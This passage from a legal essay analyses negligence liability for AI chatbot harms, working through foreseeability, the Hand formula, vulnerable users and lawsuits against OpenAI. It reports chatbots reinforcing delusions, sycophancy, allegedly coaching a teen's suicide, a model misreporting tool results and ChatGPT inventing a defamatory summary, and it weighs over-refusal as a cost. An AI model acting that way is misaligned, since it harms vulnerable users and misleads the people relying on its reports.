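The formula for one user also assumes that every turn carries the same independent risk, which is doubtful for mental health. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. The risk probably also varies between people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share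 of the most emotional ones.

If all the risk in the example fell on 1% of the million users, each of those 10,000 people would have about a 3% chance of injury, and everyone else would have none. The expected total would still be about 300 injuries, because it doesn't depend on how the risk is spread, but nobody's own chance of injury would be 0.03%.

### Which number counts in law

A defendant will quote the 3 in 100 million and a claimant will quote the 300.

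The defendant can argue that negligence law protects particular people. The majority in *Palsgraf* required foreseeable danger to the plaintiff herself, and on the assumed figures, the user who sues had only a 0.03% chance of injury even after 10,000 turns. The expected number of injuries also depends on the developer's sales. A developer with 10 billion turns expects 300 injuries, while a start-up with the same model, the same safeguards and 10 million turns expects 0.3. It would be odd to call only the larger company careless, since even a bakery can be sure that someone will choke on its bread if it sells enough.

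The claimant can answer that breach concerns the defendant's conduct, and that the developer made one decision, to release the model, which covered all 10 billion turns. The Restatement's wording supports this argument, because its first factor is the likelihood that the defendant's conduct will cause harm. When the developer released the model, it could have predicted about 300 injuries, though not who would be injured. *Palsgraf* is not much of an obstacle, since the release foreseeably put every user at risk.

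In *Carroll Towing*, Judge Hand considered the bargee's whole absence since the previous afternoon, rather than the chance of an accident in any one minute of it. *Borel* is closer to a case of repeated exposure. Asbestosis develops over years, so measuring the danger from a single day's dust would have been misleading, and the Fifth Circuit considered how a working life with the product affected insulation workers. This supports adding up the risk across one user's turns, particularly where a chatbot has reinforced a false belief over many weeks. It gives less support to adding up the risk across different people, because each insulation worker faced a high risk of his own and neither case involved a tiny risk spread over millions of people.

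The claimant seems to have the better argument about the unit, at least when the claim challenges a decision to release or update a model, because a reasonable developer making that decision would want to know the total. But the defendant is right that a total of 300 does not prove carelessness by itself. Any comparison of that total with the model's benefits or the cost of a precaution has to cover the same 10 billion turns.

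### Developers and deployers

A deployer is a business that offers a developer's model to its own customers, patients or staff. Section 3 of the Restatement applies the same standard of reasonable care to developers and deployers, but their expected numbers of injuries differ because each is responsible for its own conduct. Suppose a deployer's users generate 200,000 turns a year. At a rate of 3 injuries per 100 million turns, the deployer would expect 0.006 injuries a year, or one in about 170 years. It could reasonably regard that risk as remote if it had no reason to think its users were unusual.

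Fifty thousand deployers of that size would together generate all 10 billion turns and all 300 injuries. If courts looked only at each deployer's own figure, every deployer could call its risk negligible. It is fairer to judge the developer by the total, because the developer is best placed to see it and can change the model for everyone.

A deployer may know more about its users, however. A company that puts a general-purpose model into an app for people recovering from psychosis can't rely on the average rate for all ChatGPT users. It also has precautions that the developer lacks, such as asking about a user's condition or having a nurse read the conversations. A small deployer like this may have to take more care per turn than the developer does.

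### Users who are known to be vulnerable

The English authority on known susceptibility is the House of Lords' *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950). Edward Paris worked in a council garage and was practically blind in his left eye. In May 1947 he was hitting a bolt with a steel hammer to free it when a piece of metal flew into his right eye and blinded it. The council had not given him goggles. Experienced witnesses said that mechanics doing this work never wore them, and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. It reasoned that his disability would have mattered if it had made an injury more likely, but not because it made the consequences of an injury more serious.

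A majority of the House of Lords disagreed and restored the judgment for Paris. Lord Simonds dissented because he thought the trial judge had neglected how serious the risk was, but even he accepted that an employer owes a duty to each employee individually and must consider how badly that person would be hurt. The case does not bind US courts, but its reasoning fits a standard of reasonable care under all the circumstances.

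Paris was no more likely than his colleagues to be hit by a splinter, but an injury would be worse for him. A chatbot user with psychosis may be both more likely than other users to receive a harmful reply and more seriously injured by it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some in both groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

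The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that with signs this rare, its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms, and that small changes in method can change the numbers considerably. The estimates also cover a single week, so the share of users who show such signs at some point in a year is presumably higher. Bergson and colleagues treat their own 0.013% as consistent with OpenAI's figures, but the two measure different things. Theirs is the share of Vanderbilt patients whose notes, over a period of more than three years, linked a chatbot to worsening psychosis. OpenAI's figures are estimates of how many people show signs in one week, whatever the cause.

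A general average understates the risk to these users because all three links in the chain can be stronger for them. In this example, with assumed figures, vulnerable people account for 1% of turns:

| | Vulnerable users | Everyone else | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| Chance of reliance | 80% | 50% | about 50% |
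| Chance of harm | 10% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Chance of injury per turn | 8 in 100,000 | 5 in 1 billion | about 80 in 100 million |

An expert who multiplied the three averages in the last column would get only 2 in 100 million, a fortieth of the true average. The result is too low because the people most likely to receive a dangerous reply are also the most likely to believe it and be hurt by it. An expert using surveys of ordinary users can easily make this mistake, since those surveys measure reliance among people who mostly received good advice. The risk to a vulnerable user is a hundred times even the correct average.

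The difference in the first row could be even larger, judging by OpenAI's data. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, while about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If only a tenth of the bad replies answered those messages, the failure rate for them would be about 5%, a thousand times the average. The two figures come from different months and use different definitions, so this calculation only illustrates the possible scale.

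Other evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and the potential for harm mostly rose with the user's vulnerability. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* covers a study in which every tested version of ChatGPT mishandled psychotic prompts at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting. In Aarhus University's *New research*, researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard says enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. A developer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to consider this group separately.

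OpenAI could still distinguish *Paris*. The council knew that one particular man had a disability, whereas OpenAI knows that a share of its users are in distress but not who all of them are. The claimant's best reply is that the company can identify at least some of them during the conversation. OpenAI said in the same 2025 announcement that it had begun to re-route sensitive conversations to safer models, which it could not do without detecting them. If the system had flagged a conversation before the harmful reply, the case would be much closer to *Paris*.

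A defendant might also cite *Withers v Perry Chain Co Ltd* (1961), an English case that refers to *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*. In *Withers*, an employee with dermatitis went back to work although she and her employer both knew of a small risk that it would return, and the Court of Appeal decided for the employer. The comparison is weak if the user did not know of the risk, and 17 of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt were having their first psychotic episode.

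## How small a risk the law treats as foreseeable

Courts in England and Australia treat even quite unlikely events as foreseeable if the risk was real. A defendant there usually can't show that an accident was unforeseeable just because its product rarely injures anyone. The courts consider how small the risk was mainly at the next step, when they decide what a reasonable person would have done about it. US courts also weigh likelihood in deciding breach, but in many states a judge can reject a claim because the harm was unforeseeable before a jury considers breach.

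### Cricket balls over a fence

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman at a Manchester cricket club hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Miss Stone in the road outside her home. The ball cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch and travelled almost 100 yards. Two people who had been members of the club for more than 30 years called the hit altogether exceptional. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in 30 years.

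The judges accepted that another ball was likely to leave the ground one day and might hit someone, but they still decided for the club. Lord Oaksey said that "an ordinarily careful man does not take precautions against every foreseeable risk". Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking only of safety, would have thought it right to do nothing. He considered both how likely a ball was to hit someone and how badly it might hurt them, and thought the case was close to the borderline.

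Six balls in thirty years is a failure rate, and the chance of injury was much lower because the road was usually quiet. If one ball in 500 hit a person, for example, the club could expect one injury in about 2,500 years. A developer should therefore compare its chance of injuring someone with the club's, and should measure that chance over the whole activity. Lord Reid considered the chance that a ball would ever hit anyone, even over many years. On the assumed figures used earlier, about 300 people would be injured over ten billion chatbot turns, so *Bolton* offers little support to a developer operating at that scale, even if each turn is very safe.

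### Oil on the water

Lord Reid returned to the subject in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships, caught fire and damaged both. The trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought such a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. He rejected the shipowners' claim in negligence.

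The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid said that *Bolton* did not mean people may ignore every small risk, and that a reasonable person would ignore a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, because they could easily have stopped the discharge. Letting it continue was an offence and wasted the oil.

A low probability is therefore only part of a defence. A developer that knew of a rare failure would also need a reason for not fixing it, perhaps that the known remedy made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

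Five years earlier, in the first *Wagon Mound* case, the Privy Council had reached the opposite conclusion about the same fire. The wharf's owners lost because the trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. Lord Reid pointed out that the owners had a reason not to prove otherwise. If the fire was foreseeable, their welders had been careless to keep working above the oil, and under the law of the time that carelessness would have defeated the claim. A finding on foreseeability thus depends on the evidence the parties bring. Even if a developer persuades one court that a failure was unforeseeable, a later plaintiff who obtains better internal records may still win.

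### "Far-fetched or fanciful"

The High Court of Australia stated the low threshold most clearly in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). A council had dredged a channel in a lake and put up signs that read "deep water". Shirt, an inexperienced water-skier, thought the signs referred to the water beyond them. He fell in shallow water, hit his head on the bottom and was paralysed.

The council lost. Justice Mason explained that a risk may be quite unlikely, as in *Bolton*, and still be plainly foreseeable. A risk is foreseeable as long as it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". The court then decides how a reasonable person would have responded, considering the size of the risk and the cost and difficulty of reducing it.

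Critics thought this threshold was too low, and a government-commissioned review recommended raising it in 2002. New South Wales did so in its Civil Liability Act of that year, and most other Australian states have similar provisions. Under Section 5B, a person is not negligent in failing to take precautions unless

- the risk was foreseeable, meaning that the person knew or ought to have known of it;
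- the risk was "not insignificant"; and
- a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the precautions.

The review panel intended "not insignificant" to require a higher probability than Mason's test, but a lower one than a phrase such as "substantial risk" would. Neither the panel nor the Act specified a number. In *Shaw v Thomas* (2010), the state's Court of Appeal described the new standard as more demanding, but "not by very much".

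Most of the failures discussed so far would easily pass Mason's test. A company can hardly call a failure fanciful if it has written a grader to count it, as OpenAI did for replies that reinforce delusional beliefs. The Australian statute gives a defendant more room to argue, because it concerns the risk of harm and most failures harm nobody. The statute also doesn't specify whether to count that risk per turn or across all uses, so the parties would have to argue over this, much as they would in the United States.

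### Duty, breach and scope in US courts

US law has no single threshold like Mason's. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause, so a defendant whose system rarely fails can argue under any or all of these that the harm was unforeseeable. The failure rate may carry different weight under each.

Florida and California matter most at present because plaintiffs have brought prominent chatbot cases there. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a man using a trenching machine struck an underground electric cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a "zone of risk", meaning a general threat of harm to others. Proximate cause depends on whether the specific injury was foreseeable, although the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The judge deciding duty therefore considers a broader, and so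 more probable, danger than the jury does when deciding proximate cause.

California courts also decide duty in general terms. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist left the road, hit the truck and died. The California Supreme Court asked whether it was foreseeable that a vehicle leaving a freeway might hit one parked beside it. It did not require the truck driver to have foreseen this motorist or the reason he left the road. A California judge would similarly have to ask whether a kind of chatbot failure could foreseeably cause a kind of injury, and leave the details of the particular conversation to the jury.

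### How the description sets the probability

These rules matter because a risk becomes less probable with every detail added to its description. If A and B are two events, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the result can't be greater than P(A). The table applies this to one kind of chatbot failure.

| Description of the event | Probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reinforces a delusional, manic or paranoid belief | 5.2 in 100,000 replies, as measured by OpenAI |
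| It does so, and the user acts on the belief | Lower, with no reliable estimate |
| It does so, and the user injures themselves or someone else as a result | Lower still, with no reliable estimate |
| It does so, and this man attacks this relative on this day | Practically zero |

If courts used the description in the last row, almost any claim would fail, because the chance of nearly every accident is practically zero when it is described in such detail. The chance that a cricket ball would hit Miss Stone, in that road on that afternoon, was practically zero too. The description in the first row is too broad, because it covers a failure and not an injury.

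Courts have not always described the foreseeable risk at the same level of detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker let a cover slip into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned Doughty. The Court of Appeal decided for the employer because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. If the court had described the risk as burns from hot liquid, Doughty would have had a much stronger case.

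A broad description of the risk can also favour the defendant. In *Tapp v Australian Bushmen's Campdraft & Rodeo Association* (2022), a rider suffered a serious spinal injury when her horse slipped on a badly worn arena surface. New South Wales law excludes liability for the obvious risks of dangerous recreational activities, and the general risk of falling off a horse is obvious. The majority of the High Court of Australia described the risk more narrowly, as a fall caused by the deteriorating surface. That risk was not obvious to the rider, so she won. An AI developer might similarly argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A plaintiff could answer that few people know a chatbot may agree with a user, over several weeks, that the user's family is plotting against them.

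The most useful description of the risk is usually the one that fits the precaution the plaintiff proposes. Suppose a plaintiff argues that the developer should have trained its model not to endorse paranoid beliefs. That training would have made every injury that follows from such an endorsement less likely, so the probability should cover all of them, regardless of who was hurt or how. It should not cover injuries from wrong doses of medicine, which the training would not prevent.

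The description of the danger that the plaintiff chooses should apply throughout the claim. A plaintiff who uses the high probability of "harmful advice" to prove foreseeability cannot then count only the small burden of preventing one unusual kind of advice. Nor should a defendant be allowed to weigh the probability of one man's crime against the burden of preventing all harmful conversations.

### Who could have foreseen it

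The academic argument about AI largely concerns this choice of description. Abungu wants courts to accept broad categories when they decide duty, and so to treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. In one example, a home agent turns on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer could have predicted that an agent with control of a stove might cause a fire, even though it could not have predicted that particular event.

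His main reason is that developers are partly responsible for the unpredictability. They choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and choose to let agents act without supervision. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers use the results of those choices as a defence.

Abungu's category covers almost any injury an agent could cause, so it would do little to separate strong claims from weak ones. He accepts this at the duty stage because he wants courts to keep examining the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause. His proposal concerns only personal injury caused by agents that carry out many steps with little or no human oversight, so a plaintiff injured after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot would have to argue that the same reasoning applies.

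According to Abungu, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would change the test for proximate cause so that developers are liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. That would help a plaintiff at a later stage of the case, where Abungu's change to duty would not. Maarten Herbosch also thinks a foreseeable category of harm should be enough, and sees no need to overhaul negligence law.

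Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* focuses on who can foresee the harm. She argues that people predict each other's behaviour from shared experience, which is a poor guide to an AI system that sounds human but makes different mistakes. Ordinary users therefore shouldn't be expected to foresee a failure. Developers could foresee much more if they tested thoroughly, but have little incentive to.

Rane cites a suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury found Tesla liable but put about two-thirds of the blame on the driver, so the argument had considerable effect, although Rane says the jury was not convinced.

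She also doubts that even the developers could explain exactly why a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. A defendant might use this to argue that the crash was unforeseeable, but explaining one failure is a different task from predicting how often such failures occur. OpenAI correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, without having to explain any single false report. An insurer can likewise predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

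Rane proposes a legal presumption that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut it by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. Such a test would come close to measuring how often the model fails in deployment, so the presumption would give developers a reason to produce the evidence that outsiders now find hardest to get.

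### Doubts about general-purpose models

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics, is more cautious about the companies that build general-purpose models. In July 2026 it published a statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. The statement is not binding, but courts may find it persuasive.

*AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the taskforce thinks these developers are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. People use such models for so many purposes that a claimant may find it hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. The maker of a specialised tool is more exposed to liability. For example, a company that sells software for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was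 likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect.

The phrase "insufficiently tested" is ambiguous. It may refer to a hospital or other business that adopts a model without checking that it suits the task. If it covered the developer's own failure to test, a developer would be safer from liability the less it tested. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that reasonable care can include finding out how dangerous a product is.

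The taskforce's doubt is most persuasive for unusual uses, such as a quarry operator asking a chatbot when to set off explosives. It is much less so for health questions and emotional support, which are foreseeable however general the model is. OpenAI has published how many people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, and it monitors conversations for signs of psychosis and suicidal planning.

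The taskforce also distinguishes between what an AI system does by itself and what someone else does with it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that liability for autonomous acts is "highly likely" unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" suggest that the acts can be described in general terms, close to the description Herbosch prefers. But the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have used its power to prevent the misuse. Liability for misuse would require more extreme circumstances the more general the system's purpose is.

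A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will commit crimes. The firm doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. A chatbot's developer, unlike a knife manufacturer, can also often detect signs of danger while someone is using the product.

### What the plaintiffs allege

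In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the best-known US cases, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

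OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those responses may help OpenAI show that it took care. They may also help his parents show that the harm was foreseeable, because ChatGPT presumably detected signs of danger each time it recommended help.

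The other case arose from a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) that killed two people and wounded five. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman in federal court in Florida. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified the gunman's weapons from photographs and explained how to use them. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has brought a separate suit.

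In a passage quoted by ABC 17 News, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT's design created an "obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public". This is the general threat that Florida law requires for a duty of care. Joshi also makes a narrower allegation, that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that the user was planning an imminent attack.

The narrow allegation avoids the usual problem with detailed descriptions, because these details are things OpenAI could have learned before the attack. Suppose that one user in 10 million is planning a mass shooting. Suppose also that a certain pattern of questions about guns, crowds and publicity appears in the chats of 80% of those users and one in 100,000 of the others. The chance that someone with that pattern is planning an attack is then

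(0.8 × 0.0000001) / (0.8 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.8%

or about one in 126. These figures are invented, but they show how a conversation can make a remote danger thousands of times more probable while leaving most people who match the pattern innocent. A risk of one in 126 that someone will commit mass murder is not far-fetched. What OpenAI should do about the other 125 people is a question about breach.

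OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument responds to the allegation that OpenAI should have recognised his plan. It is weaker against the broad allegation, because a defendant can foresee a kind of crime without knowing who will commit it. OpenAI's better argument may be that the law rarely holds one person responsible for another's deliberate crime.

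### What the courts have decided

Early rulings in these cases have dealt mainly with other issues or have assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US District Judge Anne Conway allowed most of a suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed. Futurism reports that she was not persuaded, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides that the alleged facts, if proved, could support it, so the ruling did not establish that the boy's death was foreseeable. If OpenAI lost its motion in Florida, that decision would not establish foreseeability either.

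A ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI* bears more directly on how to describe the risk. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of a separate state suit over his mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about. OpenAI might have known that users might harm themselves without knowing that they might harm others.

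The decision was about whether two lawsuits overlapped, and Seeborg did not rule on what OpenAI could foresee. But if other judges separate the risks in the same way, plaintiffs will need evidence of the particular risk in their case. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning would help in a case about suicide, but it is little evidence of the risk of violence towards relatives.

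OpenAI published that estimate in October 2025, after all of these deaths, so the estimate alone cannot prove what the company knew at the time. OpenAI publicly explained GPT-4o's sycophancy in May 2025, after Adam Raine and the FSU victims had died but three months before Soelberg and his mother did. For the earlier deaths, the plaintiffs will need internal records, and Joshi alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative.

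Later plaintiffs will have an easier time showing that the harm was foreseeable. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced three more negligence suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Complaints give the company notice of the kind of injury to investigate, even though they don't prove their allegations.

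## Weighing probability against severity and the cost of precautions

A defendant can foresee an injury and still act reasonably if preventing it would be too burdensome relative to the harm avoided. Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of injury (P) multiplied by the severity of the injury (L). It is easy to use the wrong quantities in this formula.

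### The harm that one precaution would avoid

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge *Anna C* broke loose, hit a tanker and sank while her bargee was ashore. The Second Circuit counted his absence against the barge's owner only for the harm he could have prevented by being aboard. He could not have prevented the collision, because the men who had retied the lines would have ignored his protests, so the owner recovered its loss from the collision in full. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a share of the loss from the sinking.

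Economists read the formula in the same way. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, compares the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it would reduce the expected harm. If a filter would prevent a tenth of the injuries a chatbot causes, only that tenth counts as a benefit of the filter. Hand himself, however, defined P as the full probability that the barge would break away. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue more generally that his test differed somewhat from the one economists now use.

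The economists' reading can help a defendant. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) describes *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.*, in which a company that lost money to forged checks argued that its bank should have examined every check instead of a small random sample. The First Circuit decided for the bank because examining every check would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few additional forgeries, if any. A developer could similarly defend itself by showing that the plaintiff's proposed safeguard would rarely have caught the failure.

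### A worked example

Take the assumed figures used earlier, an injury chance of 3 in 100 million per turn and 10 billion turns a year. Suppose that the average injury causes a loss of $1 million, and that a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the injury rate. Then

injuries avoided = 10 billion × 0.00000003 × 0.5 = 150

harm avoided = 150 × $1 million = $150 million

The safeguard costs a third of the harm it avoids, so leaving it out would be negligent under the formula.

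The result is the same for a single turn, where the safeguard costs 0.5 cents and prevents 1.5 cents of expected harm. The risk can be counted per turn or across all uses here, as long as the cost is counted the same way. A defendant who compares 1.5 cents per turn with the safeguard's total cost of $50 million is mixing units. If a plaintiff compares that $50 million with the full $300 million of expected harm, the benefit is overstated, because the safeguard prevents only half of that harm.

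The size of the business does matter. A company with 100 million turns a year would expect three injuries. The same safeguard would cost $50 million and prevent $1.5 million of harm, so the company would not be required to adopt it. The safeguard breaks even at about 3.3 billion turns a year. A large developer can therefore owe its users a fixed-cost safeguard that a small deployer does not, even if both use the same model with the same risk per turn.

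The small deployer may still owe its users other precautions. Suppose it could pay half a cent per turn for a second model to check each reply, which would also halve the injuries. The deployer would spend $500,000 to avoid $1.5 million of harm, so it would owe its users the check. And if the developer has already built the $50 million safeguard, the deployer's burden may be only the effort of switching it on.

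### When the probability is uncertain

The estimate of P may be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts of failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The table applies errors of those sizes to the example, assuming that the other figures are right.

| Actual chance of injury | Harm avoided | Is the $50 million safeguard due? |
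|---|---|---|
| 21 times lower than estimated | about $7 million | No |
| 5 times lower | $30 million | No |
| 2 times lower | $75 million | Yes |
| As estimated | $150 million | Yes |
| 2 times higher | $300 million | Yes |
| 5 times higher | $750 million | Yes |
| 21 times higher | about $3.2 billion | Yes |

The answer changes only if the estimate is more than three times too high. The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 wouldn't help the defendant, because it was too low.

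It is often easier to work out the break-even probability than to defend a precise estimate. If r is the share of injuries that the safeguard prevents and N is the number of turns, the safeguard is due when

P > B / (r × L × N)

In the example, this is $50 million / (0.5 × $1 million × 10 billion), or 1 in 100 million. The parties then only need to argue about whether the true chance is above or below that figure.

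An expert can also express the break-even point in terms of the least certain assumption. The estimate of 3 in 100 million depends partly on the assumption that one in 1,000 people who act on a dangerous reply is injured. If the other assumptions are right, the safeguard is required if the true share is more than about one in 3,000. A doctor could give a useful opinion on whether the share is that high, but probably not on whether the chance of injury per turn is above 1 in 100 million.

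Suppose the experts agree only that P is within a factor of ten of the estimate in either direction. The safeguard would then avoid between $15 million and $1.5 billion of harm. If it cost $10 million, negligence law would require it whatever the true value of P in that range, and if it cost $2 billion, the law would not require it at all. The uncertainty matters only if the cost falls between the two harm figures, so a plaintiff with weak evidence about P should look for a cheap precaution.

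When the safeguard's price falls within the range, the middle estimate can mislead. Suppose that three probabilities are equally likely: 3 in a billion, 3 in 100 million and 3 in 10 million. Their average is about 11 in 100 million, nearly four times the middle value, and the expected harm avoided is about $555 million. If all three probabilities were a sixth as large, the safeguard would avoid only $25 million in expected harm at the middle value, but about $92 million on average, so reasonable care would still require it at a price of $50 million.

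The defendant can respond that nearly all of this average comes from the highest value, and that nobody has shown that value to be as likely as the others. That is a fair objection, and the plaintiff will need evidence to answer it, such as earlier forecasts that proved too low by a similar factor. But a developer can't justify leaving out a safeguard just by showing that its middle estimate was below the break-even point.

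Testing can also be worth paying for. With the first three values, a developer that knew nothing more should buy the safeguard, but in one case out of three it would spend $50 million to avoid $15 million of harm. A test that revealed the true rate would save the developer $35 million in that case, so it would be worth up to about $12 million.

### Refusals and side effects

The cost of a safeguard includes losses to users as well as what the developer pays. If the safeguard wrongly blocks one harmless turn in 1,000, and each refusal costs the user $1 in time and lost help, the refusals add $10 million to the burden. That brings the total to $60 million, and the safeguard in the example is still required. If it wrongly blocks one turn in 100, the burden rises to $150 million, which cancels the benefit.

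A narrower safeguard may do better. If it ran only in conversations with signs of distress, and those made up 1% of turns, wrongly blocking one in 100 of those turns would cost users $1 million. Whether it prevented enough injuries would depend on how much of the risk fell in those conversations.

Users bear most of the burden when a chatbot refuses to answer, and Jaeger notes that scholars disagree about whether B includes burdens on anyone but the defendant. Leaving out users' losses would be odd in a formula that counts their injuries. It would also understate the burden of having a chatbot refuse every difficult question.

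Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would have reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under a negligence standard, it should have to pay only if its decision to allow the answer was unjustified. He acknowledges that legal costs and mistaken verdicts may still make developers too cautious.

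A refusal can itself injure someone, for example a person who takes a dangerous dose because the chatbot would not explain the limit. More generally, if a safeguard reduces one failure and increases another, it is due only when

B < harm avoided − harm added

If the safeguard in the example prevented 150 injuries but caused 60, the net benefit would be $90 million. Reasonable care would still require the safeguard in that case, but not if it caused more than 100 injuries.

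A defendant could object to the accuracy-first instruction used to reduce Gemini's sycophancy, described earlier, because it made the model's responses colder. If the plaintiff instead proposed the balanced instruction, which did not have that effect, the defendant would need a different objection.

A plaintiff may also argue that the developer should not have released the model at all. Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can cover that decision, because courts look for a precaution the defendant failed to take while carrying out an activity. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

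In the formula, the burden of not releasing a model is everything its users would lose. The total expected harm in the example is 3 cents per turn, so a model passes the test if its average turn is worth more than that to users. The argument that release was negligent is more likely to succeed against a single update or feature, because users could have kept the previous version and the burden is only the value of the improvement.

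### Walters v. OpenAI

An early ruling on negligence and AI errors involved a plaintiff who did not identify a precaution. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open documents. After he tried repeatedly, it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money.

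Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

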